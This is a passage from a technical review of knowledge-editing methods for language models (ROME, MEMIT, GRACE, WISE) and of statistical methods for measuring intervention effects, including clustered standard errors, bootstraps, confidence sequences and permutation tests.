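Ranking the two answers at random would score 50% in every column, so MEMIT's result for neighbours is close to chance. AlphaEdit does much better but still scores about 20 points lower on them than the unedited model. Its guarantee covers neighbours only if their keys resemble those in the protected sample, and the keys of subjects similar to the edited one are the most likely to resemble its key.

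### Causal tracing and the choice of layer

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where ROME should edit. Causal tracing, the form of activation patching that Zhang and Nanda later examined, corrupts the subject with random noise and then restores some of the original activations. A component's effect is how much restoring its activation raises the probability of the correct answer.

On 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the MLP outputs at the subject's last token, in ten neighbouring layers centred on layer 17, raised it to 15.0%, recovering about a third of the loss. Restoring attention outputs at that token had about a quarter of the effect. When the researchers froze the MLP outputs at that token in their noisy state, restoring the residual stream in the lowest layers no longer helped, which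 suggests that the information has to pass through the MLP layers in between.

Tracing does not single out one layer, though. Restoring a single MLP layer generally had a negligible effect, and *But is it really in Rome*, a forum post, argues that restoring a ten-layer window can't show that one layer holds the fact. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak also depends on the kind of corruption. The last token is not always the important one either. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the effect was concentrated at "Mitsubishi".

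Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing predicts where an edit will succeed. They used ROME to edit each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew at nine layers, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect for the same fact and layer. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was −0.13. The layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

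Those two percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance must come from the gap between the last layer and the others, which leaves little for any other predictor to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried four editing methods on five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these experiments, the layer alone explained an average of 58.5% of the variance. That left plenty for tracing to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points.

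Both sets of results can be right because tracing identifies where the intact model carries information about a fact, while editing tests where an added vector can override that information. Suppose layers 12–16 together add 5 to the logit of "Seattle", and an edit at layer 6 raises the logit of "Paris" by 9. The answer changes even if layers 12–16 do exactly what they did before. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. They find this surprising because later layers depend on receiving the right input. It is less surprising given that the models Lad and colleagues tested still performed well after two neighbouring middle blocks were swapped.

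Meng and colleagues averaged over facts and found that edits generalised best in the middle layers, roughly where the average tracing effect was largest. Hase and colleagues instead looked at differences between individual facts. Tracing may still help in choosing the token position, because edits at the subject's last token worked best on average. But a successful edit at a given layer is poor evidence that the model originally stored the fact there.

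### What else an edit changes

ROME computes its key at the subject's last token, so the key doesn't depend on the text that follows. The edit therefore adds the same vector whether the prompt is about where the Space Needle is, how tall it is or where it is not. Later layers have to select the relevant part of that vector. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edited models on questions with the opposite meaning and concluded that most of the apparent success of current methods comes from shortcuts that push the model towards the new answer. Tying an edit to the subject alone could plausibly produce such shortcuts.

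The edit also works in only one direction. A prompt such as "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the" does not contain the subject's name, so the key never appears before the answer. Meng and colleagues note that changing the reverse association requires a second edit.

Editing one fact about a subject may also change other statements about that subject. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine, though the edit specified neither claim. The model still gave astronomy as the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, as it had before the edit.

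Recent methods can make a model reproduce thousands of new answers to the exact prompts used in editing, but they succeed much less often when the wording changes. *KLOD* (2026) made 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and required the model to generate the new answers. Four of the versions tested succeeded on at least 99.6% of the edit prompts but on only 48.0–61.6% of the paraphrases. ROME scored 96.4% on paraphrases in GPT-2 XL in 2022, but on an easier test, which only required the new answer to be more probable than the old one.

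### Teacher forcing and free generation

Many evaluations use teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of the answer from the correct preceding tokens. In free generation, the model continues from its own output, and *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that one wrong token can change everything after it. Suppose an answer has three tokens and the model gets each right 80% of the time. Its score on a teacher-forced test that counts matching tokens is 80%, but if the errors are independent, it generates the whole answer correctly only about 51% of the time.

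Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, used editing to correct models' wrong answers to questions, making each edit to a fresh copy of the model. For Llama-2-7B, six methods averaged about 96% success in the usual test and 38.5% in a realistic one. The realistic-test average includes two methods that store edits outside the original weights and did very badly. In that test, ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%.

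They then changed the test in steps, using Llama-3-8B and 3,000 questions. FT-M is a fine-tuning method, and the last two columns cover the methods that store edits separately.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, share of tokens correct | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Free generation, cut off at the target's length | 100% | 96.7% | 92.9% | 99.6% | 76.5% |
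| Same, with a language model judging the answer | 100% | 95.4% | 88.6% | 99.2% | 70.0% |
| Same, but the model decides when to stop | 20.2% | 47.8% | 46.1% | 30.1% | 4.6% |
| Same, with task instructions before the question | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

Yang and colleagues blame both teacher forcing and the cut-off, but in this sequence the cut-off matters far more. Switching to free generation lowered ROME's score by 1.8 points, while letting the model decide when to stop lowered it by 47.6. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or contradicted it. One wrote that April Fools' Day ends at noon on "April 1st" and then that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. Teacher forcing matters more after task instructions, where switching to free generation lowered ROME's score from 93.0% to 85.1%.

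A correct answer followed by nonsense is useless to someone reading the output, but it does show that the edit changed the intended prediction, so whether it counts as a failed edit depends on the purpose. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) also objects that evaluations often let models write up to 512 tokens, although most target answers have fewer than five. Its main criticism, which applies to every test in the table, is that correct output doesn't establish that the new fact has replaced the old one inside the model.

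Comparing two probabilities can be even more misleading. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025), MEND scored 51.5% by that measure after 1,000 edits, but the model generated the new answer and not the old one in only 1.8% of cases. A model too damaged to favor either answer would be expected to score near 50%. The measure can also reverse a ranking. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025), MEMIT was the best editor on CounterFact by multiple choice and the worst by two other measures.

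### Damage after many edits

Each edit slightly changes the output for every key that isn't exactly at right angles to its own. If the unwanted changes from different edits point in unrelated directions, their mean squares add, so 1,000 edits disturb an average output about 32 times as much as one edit does. ROME's matrix C describes ordinary text and doesn't specifically protect the facts inserted earlier, so new edits can also undo old ones. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports both problems in GPT-J. Scores on neighbouring facts fell steadily under both ROME and MEMIT, although MEMIT lost just over a third as many earlier edits as ROME did.

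When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, ROME's success in free generation fell to 0.1% in all three models, and MEMIT's was at most 0.2%. FT-M did best, averaging 40.5%. MEMIT did much better when it received all the edits in a single batch, because its formula then balances the new facts against each other, but none of the batch methods they tried reached 30% after 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. The newer results in *KLOD* are far better on the original prompts, so editing does not inevitably cause this collapse.

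Suresh and Hariharan extended AlphaEdit's test from 3,000 edits to 10,000. The table shows how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on the edit prompt.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

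The figures near 50% are what a random ranking would give, so they suggest that the models had stopped distinguishing between the answers. They don't mean that half the edits survived. GPT-J's return to 97.8% is hard to explain, because further edits computed from a broken model's activations seem unlikely to repair it. The model's scores on general language tasks also declined only gradually over the same range. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real, and a fault in the test at 5,000 edits would explain the return more easily.

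Their other tests give better evidence of lasting damage. By 10,000 edits, Llama-3-8B's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1 on the exam questions in MMLU, and from above 0.8 to below 0.1 on the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ. Text quality may suffer much earlier. After 2,000 edits, the models wrote incoherent text even when their probability scores matched the original paper's. Suresh and Hariharan fixed one fault in the text-generation code, but the text stayed incoherent, and they could not determine whether the edits or the code caused the problem.

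The method also depends on the architecture. It worked well in Qwen2.5-3B (99.8%) but reached only 45.3% in Gemma-2-2B. Gemma 2 normalises the MLP layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, so the residual stream does not receive the Δk that the formula assumes. AlphaEdit's apparent failure in Phi-3 is weak evidence about editing, because the test itself seems not to have worked there. The unedited Phi-3 already preferred the false answer 46.4% of the time, compared with 8–22% for the other models.

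### Edits with a trigger

An editor can avoid this build-up by storing each edit separately and applying it only where a trigger signal fires, as in the conditional interventions on activations. GRACE, from Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, leaves all the weights unchanged. For each edit it stores a key k_i (the vector entering a chosen layer), a value v_i and a radius ε_i. If h is the incoming vector and k_i is the nearest stored key, the layer's output becomes

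v_i if ‖h − k_i‖ < ε_i, and the normal output otherwise

GRACE uses gradient descent to find the value that produces the new answer. In text-generating models, it replaces only the vector at the prompt's last token. When a new edit falls near an existing key with the same answer, GRACE enlarges that key's radius. If the answers differ, it gives each key a radius of half the distance between the two keys.

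The radius determines which kind of error is more common. Suppose four paraphrases of an edited question lie at distances 1, 2, 4 and 7 from the key, and three unrelated questions lie at 5, 9 and 12. With a radius of 3, the edit applies to two paraphrases and no unrelated questions. With a radius of 6, it applies to three paraphrases and one unrelated question, and with a radius of 8, it applies to all four paraphrases and the same unrelated question. No radius avoids both kinds of error, because the unrelated question at 5 is closer to the key than the paraphrase at 7.

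WISE, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, combines a trigger with edited weights. It copies one layer's W_out into a "side memory" W′ and trains only the copy on the new facts. With a as the vector of activations, the trigger signal is

s = ‖(W′ − W)a‖

The score s is the length of the change that switching to the side memory W′ would make to the layer's output. Training raises s on edited questions and lowers it on unrelated text. The model uses W′ only when s is above a threshold, which is the smallest s recorded for any edit so far, so adding edits can lower the threshold but never raise it. With a lower threshold, the model uses W′ for more paraphrases of edited questions, but also for more unrelated questions.

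Wang and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-2-7B with a set of factual questions. Each cell shows the score after one edit and after 1,000.

| Method | Edited questions | Paraphrases | Unrelated answers preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.99 → 0.93 | 0.36 → 0.08 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.98 → 0.77 | 0.92 → 0.72 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| MEMIT, mass-editing version | 0.84 → 0.69 | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.99 → 0.62 |

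GRACE almost never activates on inputs it should leave alone, but it misses most paraphrases. Edits also rarely shared a key in Hartvigsen and colleagues' own GPT-2 XL results, where 1,392 edits needed 1,341 keys. GRACE's score of 0.0% in Yang and colleagues' test with task instructions fits this pattern, since a few extra words before the question can move the incoming vector outside a key's radius.

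WISE did poorly in Yang and colleagues' tests, though it seems to solve the problem in this table. After 1,000 edits to Llama-2-7B, it gave the new answer to 19.5% of edited questions in free generation and preserved only 18.4% of its answers to unrelated ones. GRACE preserved all of the unrelated answers but gave the new answer to just 1.5% of edited questions. With the side memory switched off, WISE computes exactly what the original model does, so the trigger must have fired wrongly on every unrelated question whose answer changed, which is at least four in five.

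## Estimating the size of an effect and its uncertainty

Most of the effects described so far are averages over one sample of text, and another sample would give a different number. To judge whether a 0.2% or a 2% rise in perplexity is real, a reader needs to know how much the figure would vary between samples. This variation depends on what the researchers averaged and how many independent pieces of text they used.

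### The quantity to be estimated

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the target of an intervention experiment as a mean:

θ = E[Y(X, I)]

Here X is an input from a stated distribution of texts, I is an intervention from a stated distribution of interventions, and Y is the score for that pair. For an MLP layer, the score can be the loss difference at one position,

d = L_without − L_with

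If the mean of d is θ nats, perplexity changes by a factor of exp(θ), so 0.01 nats is about 1%.

When Balogh removed the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small by zeroing it, perplexity rose 16.9% on Wikipedia articles, measured at all positions with a known next token. Switching to fiction, a subset of positions or mean ablation would each give a different θ. A larger sample of Wikipedia text would give a more precise estimate of the original θ but would provide no information about the others.

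The choice of interventions alone can greatly change the estimate. Asiaee compared a small network that recognises handwritten digits with a reduced version that had half as many units in one layer. Each test replaced some of the reduced layer's values with values from another image, made the matching change in the original network, and checked whether the two networks still gave the same answer. They agreed in 98.4% of tests when each value had a 10% chance of being replaced, but in only 55.9% when the chance was 50%.

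The average effect also depends on how documents are weighted. Suppose removing a layer raises the loss by 0.02 nats per token in one article of 9,000 tokens and by 0.10 nats per token in nine articles of 1,000 tokens each. The average increase is 0.06 nats per token if every token counts equally, but 0.092 if every article does. Most studies average over tokens, which gives long documents more weight.

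### Differences on the same token

The loss varies widely from token to token. It may be 0.01 nats for the second half of a familiar name and 8 nats for the first word of a new sentence. Most of this variation is unrelated to the intervention, and taking the difference between the losses with and without the intervention at each position removes it.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a difference for both designs. A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, and a 95% interval extends about two of them to each side. If A and B are the two versions of the model and r is the correlation between their scores on the same items, then

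SE_unpaired = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B)

The per-token losses of two unrelated models might have a correlation of 0.5, but those of a model and a slightly altered copy are far more strongly correlated. Suppose the loss has a standard deviation of 3 nats per token in both runs and the difference d has a standard deviation of 0.2, which corresponds to r = 0.998. On 12,000 independent tokens, the paired standard error is 0.0018 nats, or 0.18% of perplexity, compared with 0.039 nats, or 3.9%, for the unpaired one. The unpaired comparison would need 450 times as much text to be as precise. Checking whether the error bars of two perplexities overlap is a poor test, even if both come from the same text, because it ignores the pairing.

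Pairing reduces the standard error much less when the intervention changes which items go wrong. When Lazaridis and colleagues reversed one neuron's output, looping answers fell from 6 to 4 of 96, but only one item had a looping answer both times. The standard error of the difference is 3.1 answers unpaired and 2.8 paired, both larger than the difference of 2.

Running the model again on the same text does not reduce this uncertainty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise in a model's answers. A next-token loss has no answer noise, because it is calculated from the model's whole distribution and not from a sampled token. The remaining noise comes from the choice of text and from any random choices in the intervention, such as the substitute text in resample ablation.

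In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) compared two ways of choosing attention heads on four kinds of prompt. They give an interval for only one kind, whose symbols came in random order (a difference of 0.039, with an interval from 0.015 to 0.065). Each of the other three kinds had fixed wording, so repeated runs would only show that the computer gives the same result each time.

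### Tokens in one document are not independent

The calculation above treats 12,000 tokens as independent observations, but tokens from the same article share a subject, a style and a set of names. If removing a layer makes the model worse at predicting a rare surname, and the surname appears 30 times, the 30 losses amount to roughly one observation. Unless the removed layer is the last, attention in later layers also spreads the effect from one position to later ones in the same sequence.

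Suppose each sequence has m positions, d has variance σ² at each, and any two positions in the same sequence have correlation ρ. The variance of the sequence's mean combines m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

Var(mean) = (σ²/m) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. With 1,024-token sequences and ρ = 0.01, it is 11.23, so a sample of 204,800 tokens is only as informative as about 18,200 independent ones, and the true standard error is 3.35 times the naive one. Adding more documents reduces the standard error much more than using longer sequences, because each 1,024-token sequence already counts as 91 independent tokens and an infinitely long one would count as only 100 (1/ρ).

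A correlation of 0.01 is too weak to see in a scatter plot, but in groups this large it inflates the standard error as much as a strong correlation does in small groups. Miller measured the standard errors of Anthropic models' scores on three tests whose questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. The last column of the table is a rough estimate from the design-effect formula, which assumes all groups are the same size.

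| Data | Items per group | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, questions on passages | 16 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| RACE-H, questions on passages | 3 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.1 |
| MGSM, one question in ten languages | 10 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| Example above, tokens in sequences | 1,024 | – | – | 3.35 | 0.01 (assumed) |

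Errors of this size seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors reported in typical language model evaluations are 40–60% too small.

Real text doesn't have a single ρ. Neighbouring tokens probably have a higher correlation than distant ones, and the correlation depends on the intervention. Miller's formula for paired, clustered data avoids the problem by working from the differences directly:

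SE = (1/n) · √( Σ_c (Σ_i (d_ic − d̄))² )

Here d_ic is the difference at position i of document c, d̄ is the overall mean and n is the total number of positions. The inner sum adds the deviations within one document before squaring. A document contributes little if its deviations have mixed signs and largely cancel, but their sum is large if they all have the same sign.

### The cluster bootstrap

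A bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by resampling the data, and a cluster bootstrap resamples whole documents:

1. Run the model once with the layer and once without it. For each document, store the sum of the differences d and the number of positions.
2. Draw as many documents as there are in the sample, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Add up their stored sums, divide by their total number of positions, and convert the result to a change in perplexity.
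4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

The procedure requires no further runs of the model, so it takes seconds.

Suppose five documents of 100 tokens each have average differences of 0.00, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.09 nats, with an overall mean of 0.03. One resample of the documents might contain the last document twice and the first three once each, giving a mean of 0.042. Another might leave out the last document, as about a third of resamples do, and give a mean of 0.014. Across many resamples, the means have a standard deviation of 0.014. If d has a standard deviation of 0.2 per token, resampling the 500 tokens individually would give a standard deviation of only 0.009, because nearly every resample would contain about 100 tokens from the last document. The standard deviation from resampling documents is also slightly too low. Miller's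 approach with the usual small-sample correction gives 0.016, and the gap shrinks as the number of documents grows.

Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple mean, but it is more useful for ratios. For example, the average effect at positions where no consensus neuron fires is the total effect at those positions divided by the number of positions, and both totals depend on which documents are sampled.

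### What the two consensus papers resampled

The two preprints on consensus neurons in GPT-2 Small differ on this point. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh resampled "the 500K-token dataset" 10,000 times but does not say whether the unit was a token or a sequence. The published interval for the drop in neuron 2123's firing rate from the lowest to the highest consensus level is 93.8 to 94.7 percentage points, which extends 0.45 points to each side. If the 11,358 positions at the lowest level were independent, it would extend about 0.4. The published interval is therefore consistent with resampling by token, but this is weak evidence, because each sequence contains only about 23 positions at the lowest level, and clustering might widen the interval very little.

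A larger omission is that the March preprint gives no interval for its main causal result, that removing the layer does more damage at low consensus levels. It gives intervals only for firing rates and output lengths. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the contrast between the lowest and highest levels. Even if d had a standard deviation of 1 nat at the lowest level and clustering doubled the standard error, that error would be about 0.02 nats, while the difference between the two levels is 0.26 nats. The exact order of the levels is less certain. Under the same assumption, the difference between one firing neuron (32.6%) and two (31.6%) is smaller than its standard error, so the smooth decline may partly be due to chance.

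In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh resampled whole sequences, correctly explaining that tokens within a sequence are related. The method section describes 500 sequences, but the tables of effects use 204,800 tokens, or 200 sequences, so the resampling for those tables presumably drew from those 200.

Resampling sequences instead of individual tokens seems to have widened the published intervals substantially. The interval for zeroing 20 neurons runs from 1.6% to 2.5%. If tokens were independent, d would need a standard deviation of about 1 nat to produce an interval this wide. Even removing the entire layer probably gives a standard deviation of only about 0.7 nats, because its average KL divergence is 0.23 and, for small changes, the variance of the log-probability change is roughly twice the KL divergence. Zeroing 20 neurons should give a smaller standard deviation. If it were 0.3 nats, the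 design effect would be about 12, close to that in the example with ρ = 0.01.

Sequences may still be too small a unit to resample. Articles in WikiText-103 average several thousand tokens, so 200 consecutive sequences could come from only about 50 articles. If the correlation stayed at 0.01 across articles of 4,096 tokens, the 204,800 tokens would be equivalent to about 4,900 independent ones instead of 18,200. Resampling articles instead of sequences would take no more effort.

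Separate intervals for each estimate also aren't enough for every comparison. Removing Balogh's three groups of neurons together raised perplexity by 0.9 points more than the sum of the increases from removing each group separately. Whether that gap is more than noise depends on how the four estimates vary together. Balogh could have tested the gap with the existing data by computing it in each resample.

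### How much effects vary between inputs

An average effect can be precise and still not describe any individual text well. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much a component's effect varies between inputs of the same kind. They studied edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component's input. For each prompt, they replaced the value on each edge in GPT-2 Small with its value on a contrasting prompt and recorded the change in the answer.

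The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. If the effects were normally distributed, about 2% of prompts would show an effect with the opposite sign to the average. Averaging over 100 independent prompts would reduce the standard error to 5% of the mean. Edge attribution patching, a fast method that estimates the effect from gradients, was much noisier, with a standard deviation often larger than the mean. In those cases, again assuming a normal distribution, the estimate would have the wrong sign on at least one prompt in six.

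Larger problems appear when researchers use such scores to select a circuit, a small set of edges that is supposed to produce a behaviour. Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts 100 times and repeated the whole selection each time. They measured the overlap between pairs of circuits with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges in both circuits by the number in at least one. The average was 0.56, so two circuits of 20 edges would typically share about 14. A small change in an edge's score can move it across the selection cut-off, which changes the circuit even though the average effects have barely changed.

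The instability varied widely. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, all 100 resamples gave the same circuit. On the task of naming a later year than the one in the prompt, the average overlap in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was 0.33.

Changing the settings had an even stronger effect. In the same Llama model, two variants of the method found circuits of 6 and 9 edges for identifying the right person in a sentence, and the circuits shared one edge. But these circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 69% of prompts, so neither explains the behaviour, and their disagreement doesn't imply that successful circuits would differ as much.

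Circuits from newly generated prompts overlapped more (0.79) than circuits from resampled prompts, although a bootstrap should roughly imitate drawing new samples. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more stable than the individual edges. But in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits for identifying a person had an error rate of 66% with resampled prompts and 15% with new ones. The two sets of prompts must have differed in some other way, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resampling.

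They recommend reporting the overlap across at least 100 resamples and tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. A similar check would suit MLP studies that pick neurons by score, such as the search for neurons behind repetition loops. Estimating the effect of one layer fixed in advance involves no such selection, so it requires only an interval for the mean.

### Intervals that allow for repeated checks

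An ordinary 95% interval assumes that the researcher chose the sample size before starting. In practice, people check the result after 1,000 prompts and run more if it is unclear. Each check is another chance to find an effect that isn't there. If there is no effect and the researcher checks at ten evenly spaced points, at least one 95% interval will exclude zero about 19% of the time.

Asiaee's method deals with this for scores that always lie between 0 and 1. If the sample size n is fixed, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that is valid for any distribution of such scores. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample mean is within

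ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the true mean. Solving for n gives n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). For a margin of ±0.02 at 95% confidence, that is 3.69/0.0008, or about 4,600 samples.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true mean with probability 95%. A researcher can check it after every sample and stop at any time. The simplest version divides the permitted 5% error among all possible checks. The interval after n samples may fail with probability

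δ_n = 6δ / (π²n²)

and these probabilities add up to δ over all n. Putting δ_n into Hoeffding's formula gives the width. The freedom to check has a high price in this version, because a margin of ±0.02 now requires about 31,000 samples.

Asiaee's preferred version uses betting. For each candidate value m of the mean, an imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on whether the next score Y will be above or below m. Each score multiplies the capital by 1 + λ(Y − m), where the bet λ depends only on earlier scores. If m is the true mean, no strategy can make money on average, and the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The method rejects every m for which the capital reaches 20, and the remaining values form the interval. When the scores vary little, the capital grows quickly for wrong values of m, so the interval narrows quickly.

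In GPT-2 Small, Asiaee restored 13 attention heads to their normal values on corrupted sentences and measured how much of the lost logit difference this recovered, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.972. Showing that the true mean is at least 0.90 took 102 sentences with betting and 1,875 with the simple version. After 2,000 sentences, the margin was ±0.005 with betting and ±0.07 with the simple version.

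Asiaee also tested the method on the digit network with 500 repeated experiments per setting, including some in which the researcher looked at the results after every ten samples. The simple intervals always contained the true value. The betting intervals contained it in 93–100% of the runs, meeting or exceeding each of the three confidence levels tested.

Applying this to MLP layers raises two difficulties. First, the proofs assume independently drawn inputs, but tokens from the same document aren't independent. A researcher can use each document's average score as one sample, since it also lies between 0 and 1, but would then need 4,600 documents. Second, log loss has no upper limit. Clipping d to the range from −5 to 5 nats gives it a bound, but Hoeffding's formula then requires about 460,000 independent samples for a margin of 0.02 nats. Clipping also changes θ, because it limits the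 rare, very large losses that researchers use log loss to detect. The method is better suited to top-1 accuracy or the probability of the correct token. For log loss with many documents, a cluster bootstrap at a fixed sample size is more practical.

A researcher may also want to concentrate sampling on interventions suspected of failing. Asiaee weights each result by Π(I)/q(I), where Π(I) is the intervention's probability in the target distribution and q(I) is its probability under the actual sampling, so that the weighted average still estimates the original θ. In Asiaee's tests, sampling that adapted to earlier failures needed more samples than plain random sampling to confirm a high agreement rate (a median of 3,800 against 1,217) and was no faster at detecting a low one.

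### A gain of a tenth of a percent

At layer 6 of GPT-2 Medium, the gate that Balogh trained to choose between the MLP layer and a linear map lowered perplexity by 0.06%, measured on 12,000 tokens. Take a gain of 0.10% on the same amount of text, and suppose that d has a standard deviation of 0.2 nats per token. That is a reasonable guess, since the largest 5% of differences at layer 12 exceed 0.45 nats when the linear map is used everywhere. The standard error is

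0.2 / √12,000 = 0.0018 nats, or about 0.18%

The gain is only about half its standard error, and the 95% interval runs from a gain of 0.46% to a loss of 0.26%, so we can't tell from this measurement whether the gate helps or hurts. This interval assumes that the tokens are independent. If they form 1,024-token sequences with ρ = 0.01, the standard error grows to 0.61%, and the interval runs from a gain of 1.3% to a loss of 1.1%.

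More text could make a true gain of 0.10% detectable. An 80% chance of detecting it requires a standard error of about 0.036%, which would take 314,000 independent tokens or, under the same assumptions, 3.5 million tokens in about 3,400 sequences. This takes a modest amount of computation for a model as small as GPT-2 Medium.

With enough text, almost any intervention will have a statistically significant effect, because hardly any change to a network leaves the average loss exactly the same. To judge whether the effect matters, researchers need a margin below which they would ignore a difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses margins fixed in advance, so that the results can't influence them. An interval that lies entirely inside the margin is much stronger evidence that the effect is negligible than a failure to find a significant effect.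 The next table applies a margin of ±0.5% of perplexity to Balogh's groups of neurons and to the hypothetical gate.

| Change | 95% interval for perplexity | Excludes zero? | Inside ±0.5%? | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 neurons zeroed | +1.6% to +2.5% | Yes | No, entirely outside | Real and large enough to matter |
| 5 core neurons zeroed | +0.1% to +0.4% | Yes | Yes | Real but negligible |
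| Gate, tokens independent | −0.46% to +0.26% | No | Yes | Negligible in either direction |
| Gate, tokens clustered | −1.3% to +1.1% | No | No | Too little data |

The right margin depends on the purpose. An engineer might accept a 0.5% rise in perplexity if it cut MLP computation by a third, but not if the reduction were only 1%. For someone studying what a group of neurons does, the effect of removing the whole layer is a better comparison. An effect that is small on average may still be large at a few positions, as it is for the core neurons.

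## Ruling out chance, selection and generic damage

A narrow interval means researchers measured an effect precisely, but it doesn't identify the cause. Suppose a researcher picks ten neurons that are active on dates, zeroes them, and finds that the model predicts dates less well. The neurons may matter for dates, but the drop could also come from chance, from selecting the best result out of hundreds of groups, or from damage that zeroing any ten active neurons would do. Each of these alternatives needs a different control.

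### Permutation and randomisation tests

If a trigger signal has nothing to do with how much an MLP layer matters, the positions where it fires are interchangeable with all the others. A permutation test uses this fact. A researcher measures how much the layer's effect differs between positions where the signal fires and positions where it doesn't, shuffles the signal among the positions, measures the difference again, and repeats the shuffle k times. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the real one if the signal is irrelevant:

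p = (1 + number of shuffles that match or beat the real result) / (k + 1)

With k shuffles, the ones added to the numerator and denominator of the p-value count the real arrangement as one of k + 1 arrangements, all equally likely if the signal is irrelevant. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/(k + 1), which is about 0.17 for five shuffles, 0.05 for 19 and about 0.001 for 1,000.

A randomisation test uses the same formula with random interventions in place of shuffled signals. In the study of repetition loops, Lazaridis and colleagues compared each edit with five random ones. Their edit to Gemma 4 E4B beat all five both with and without thinking, so p is 1/6, or 0.17, in each mode. The two results don't combine into stronger evidence, because both comparisons used the same five random edits. They also edited 100 neurons in LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, a small model from Liquid AI, which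 reduced looping answers from 4 of 9 to 1. One of the five random edits did equally well, so p is 2/6, or 0.33.

McNemar's test compares outcomes on the same prompts with and without an edit, so it needs no random edits. When Lazaridis and colleagues reversed one neuron in the smallest Gemma model, five loops stopped and three new ones started on the held-out prompts. If the edit had no effect on how often the model loops, each of these eight changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 5–3 would occur 73% of the time. This result is therefore no evidence of an effect. An edit to 100 neurons in Qwen3.5-4B stopped 111 loops and started 34 on 400 prompts, which would be very unlikely by chance (p < 10⁻¹⁰). The test can rule out chance, but it can't show that the chosen neurons are special, because editing random neurons might also give a low p-value.

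A shuffling test has to shuffle units that are independent of each other. All 46 loops that the four original Gemma models produced on held-out prompts came from four prompts. If each prompt counts as one observation, randomly reversing the direction of each prompt's change gives only 16 combinations, so the p-value can't fall below 0.06, however many answers the models write per prompt. When Lazaridis and colleagues resampled prompts as well as answers, the reduction across all four models was 8.9 percentage points, with an interval from 1.8 to 18.0, but each model's own interval included zero.

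For next-token losses, the independent units are documents. Shuffling a signal among 200,000 tokens treats every token as independent and breaks up runs of neighbouring positions where the signal fires. It is better to shift each document's signal by a random number of positions, wrapping round at the end. This keeps the runs and the firing rate in each document and changes only which losses the signal lines up with.

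A tiny p-value can also come from testing an implausible null hypothesis. Balogh reports p below 10⁻³⁰⁰ as evidence that neuron 2123 in GPT-2 Small fires together with neuron 2, one of the seven consensus neurons, less often than chance predicts. If the two were independent, they would fire together at about 44,200 of 500,000 positions, but they did so at 18,259. Few neurons in a trained network are exactly independent, so with this much text the test would reject independence for almost any pair.

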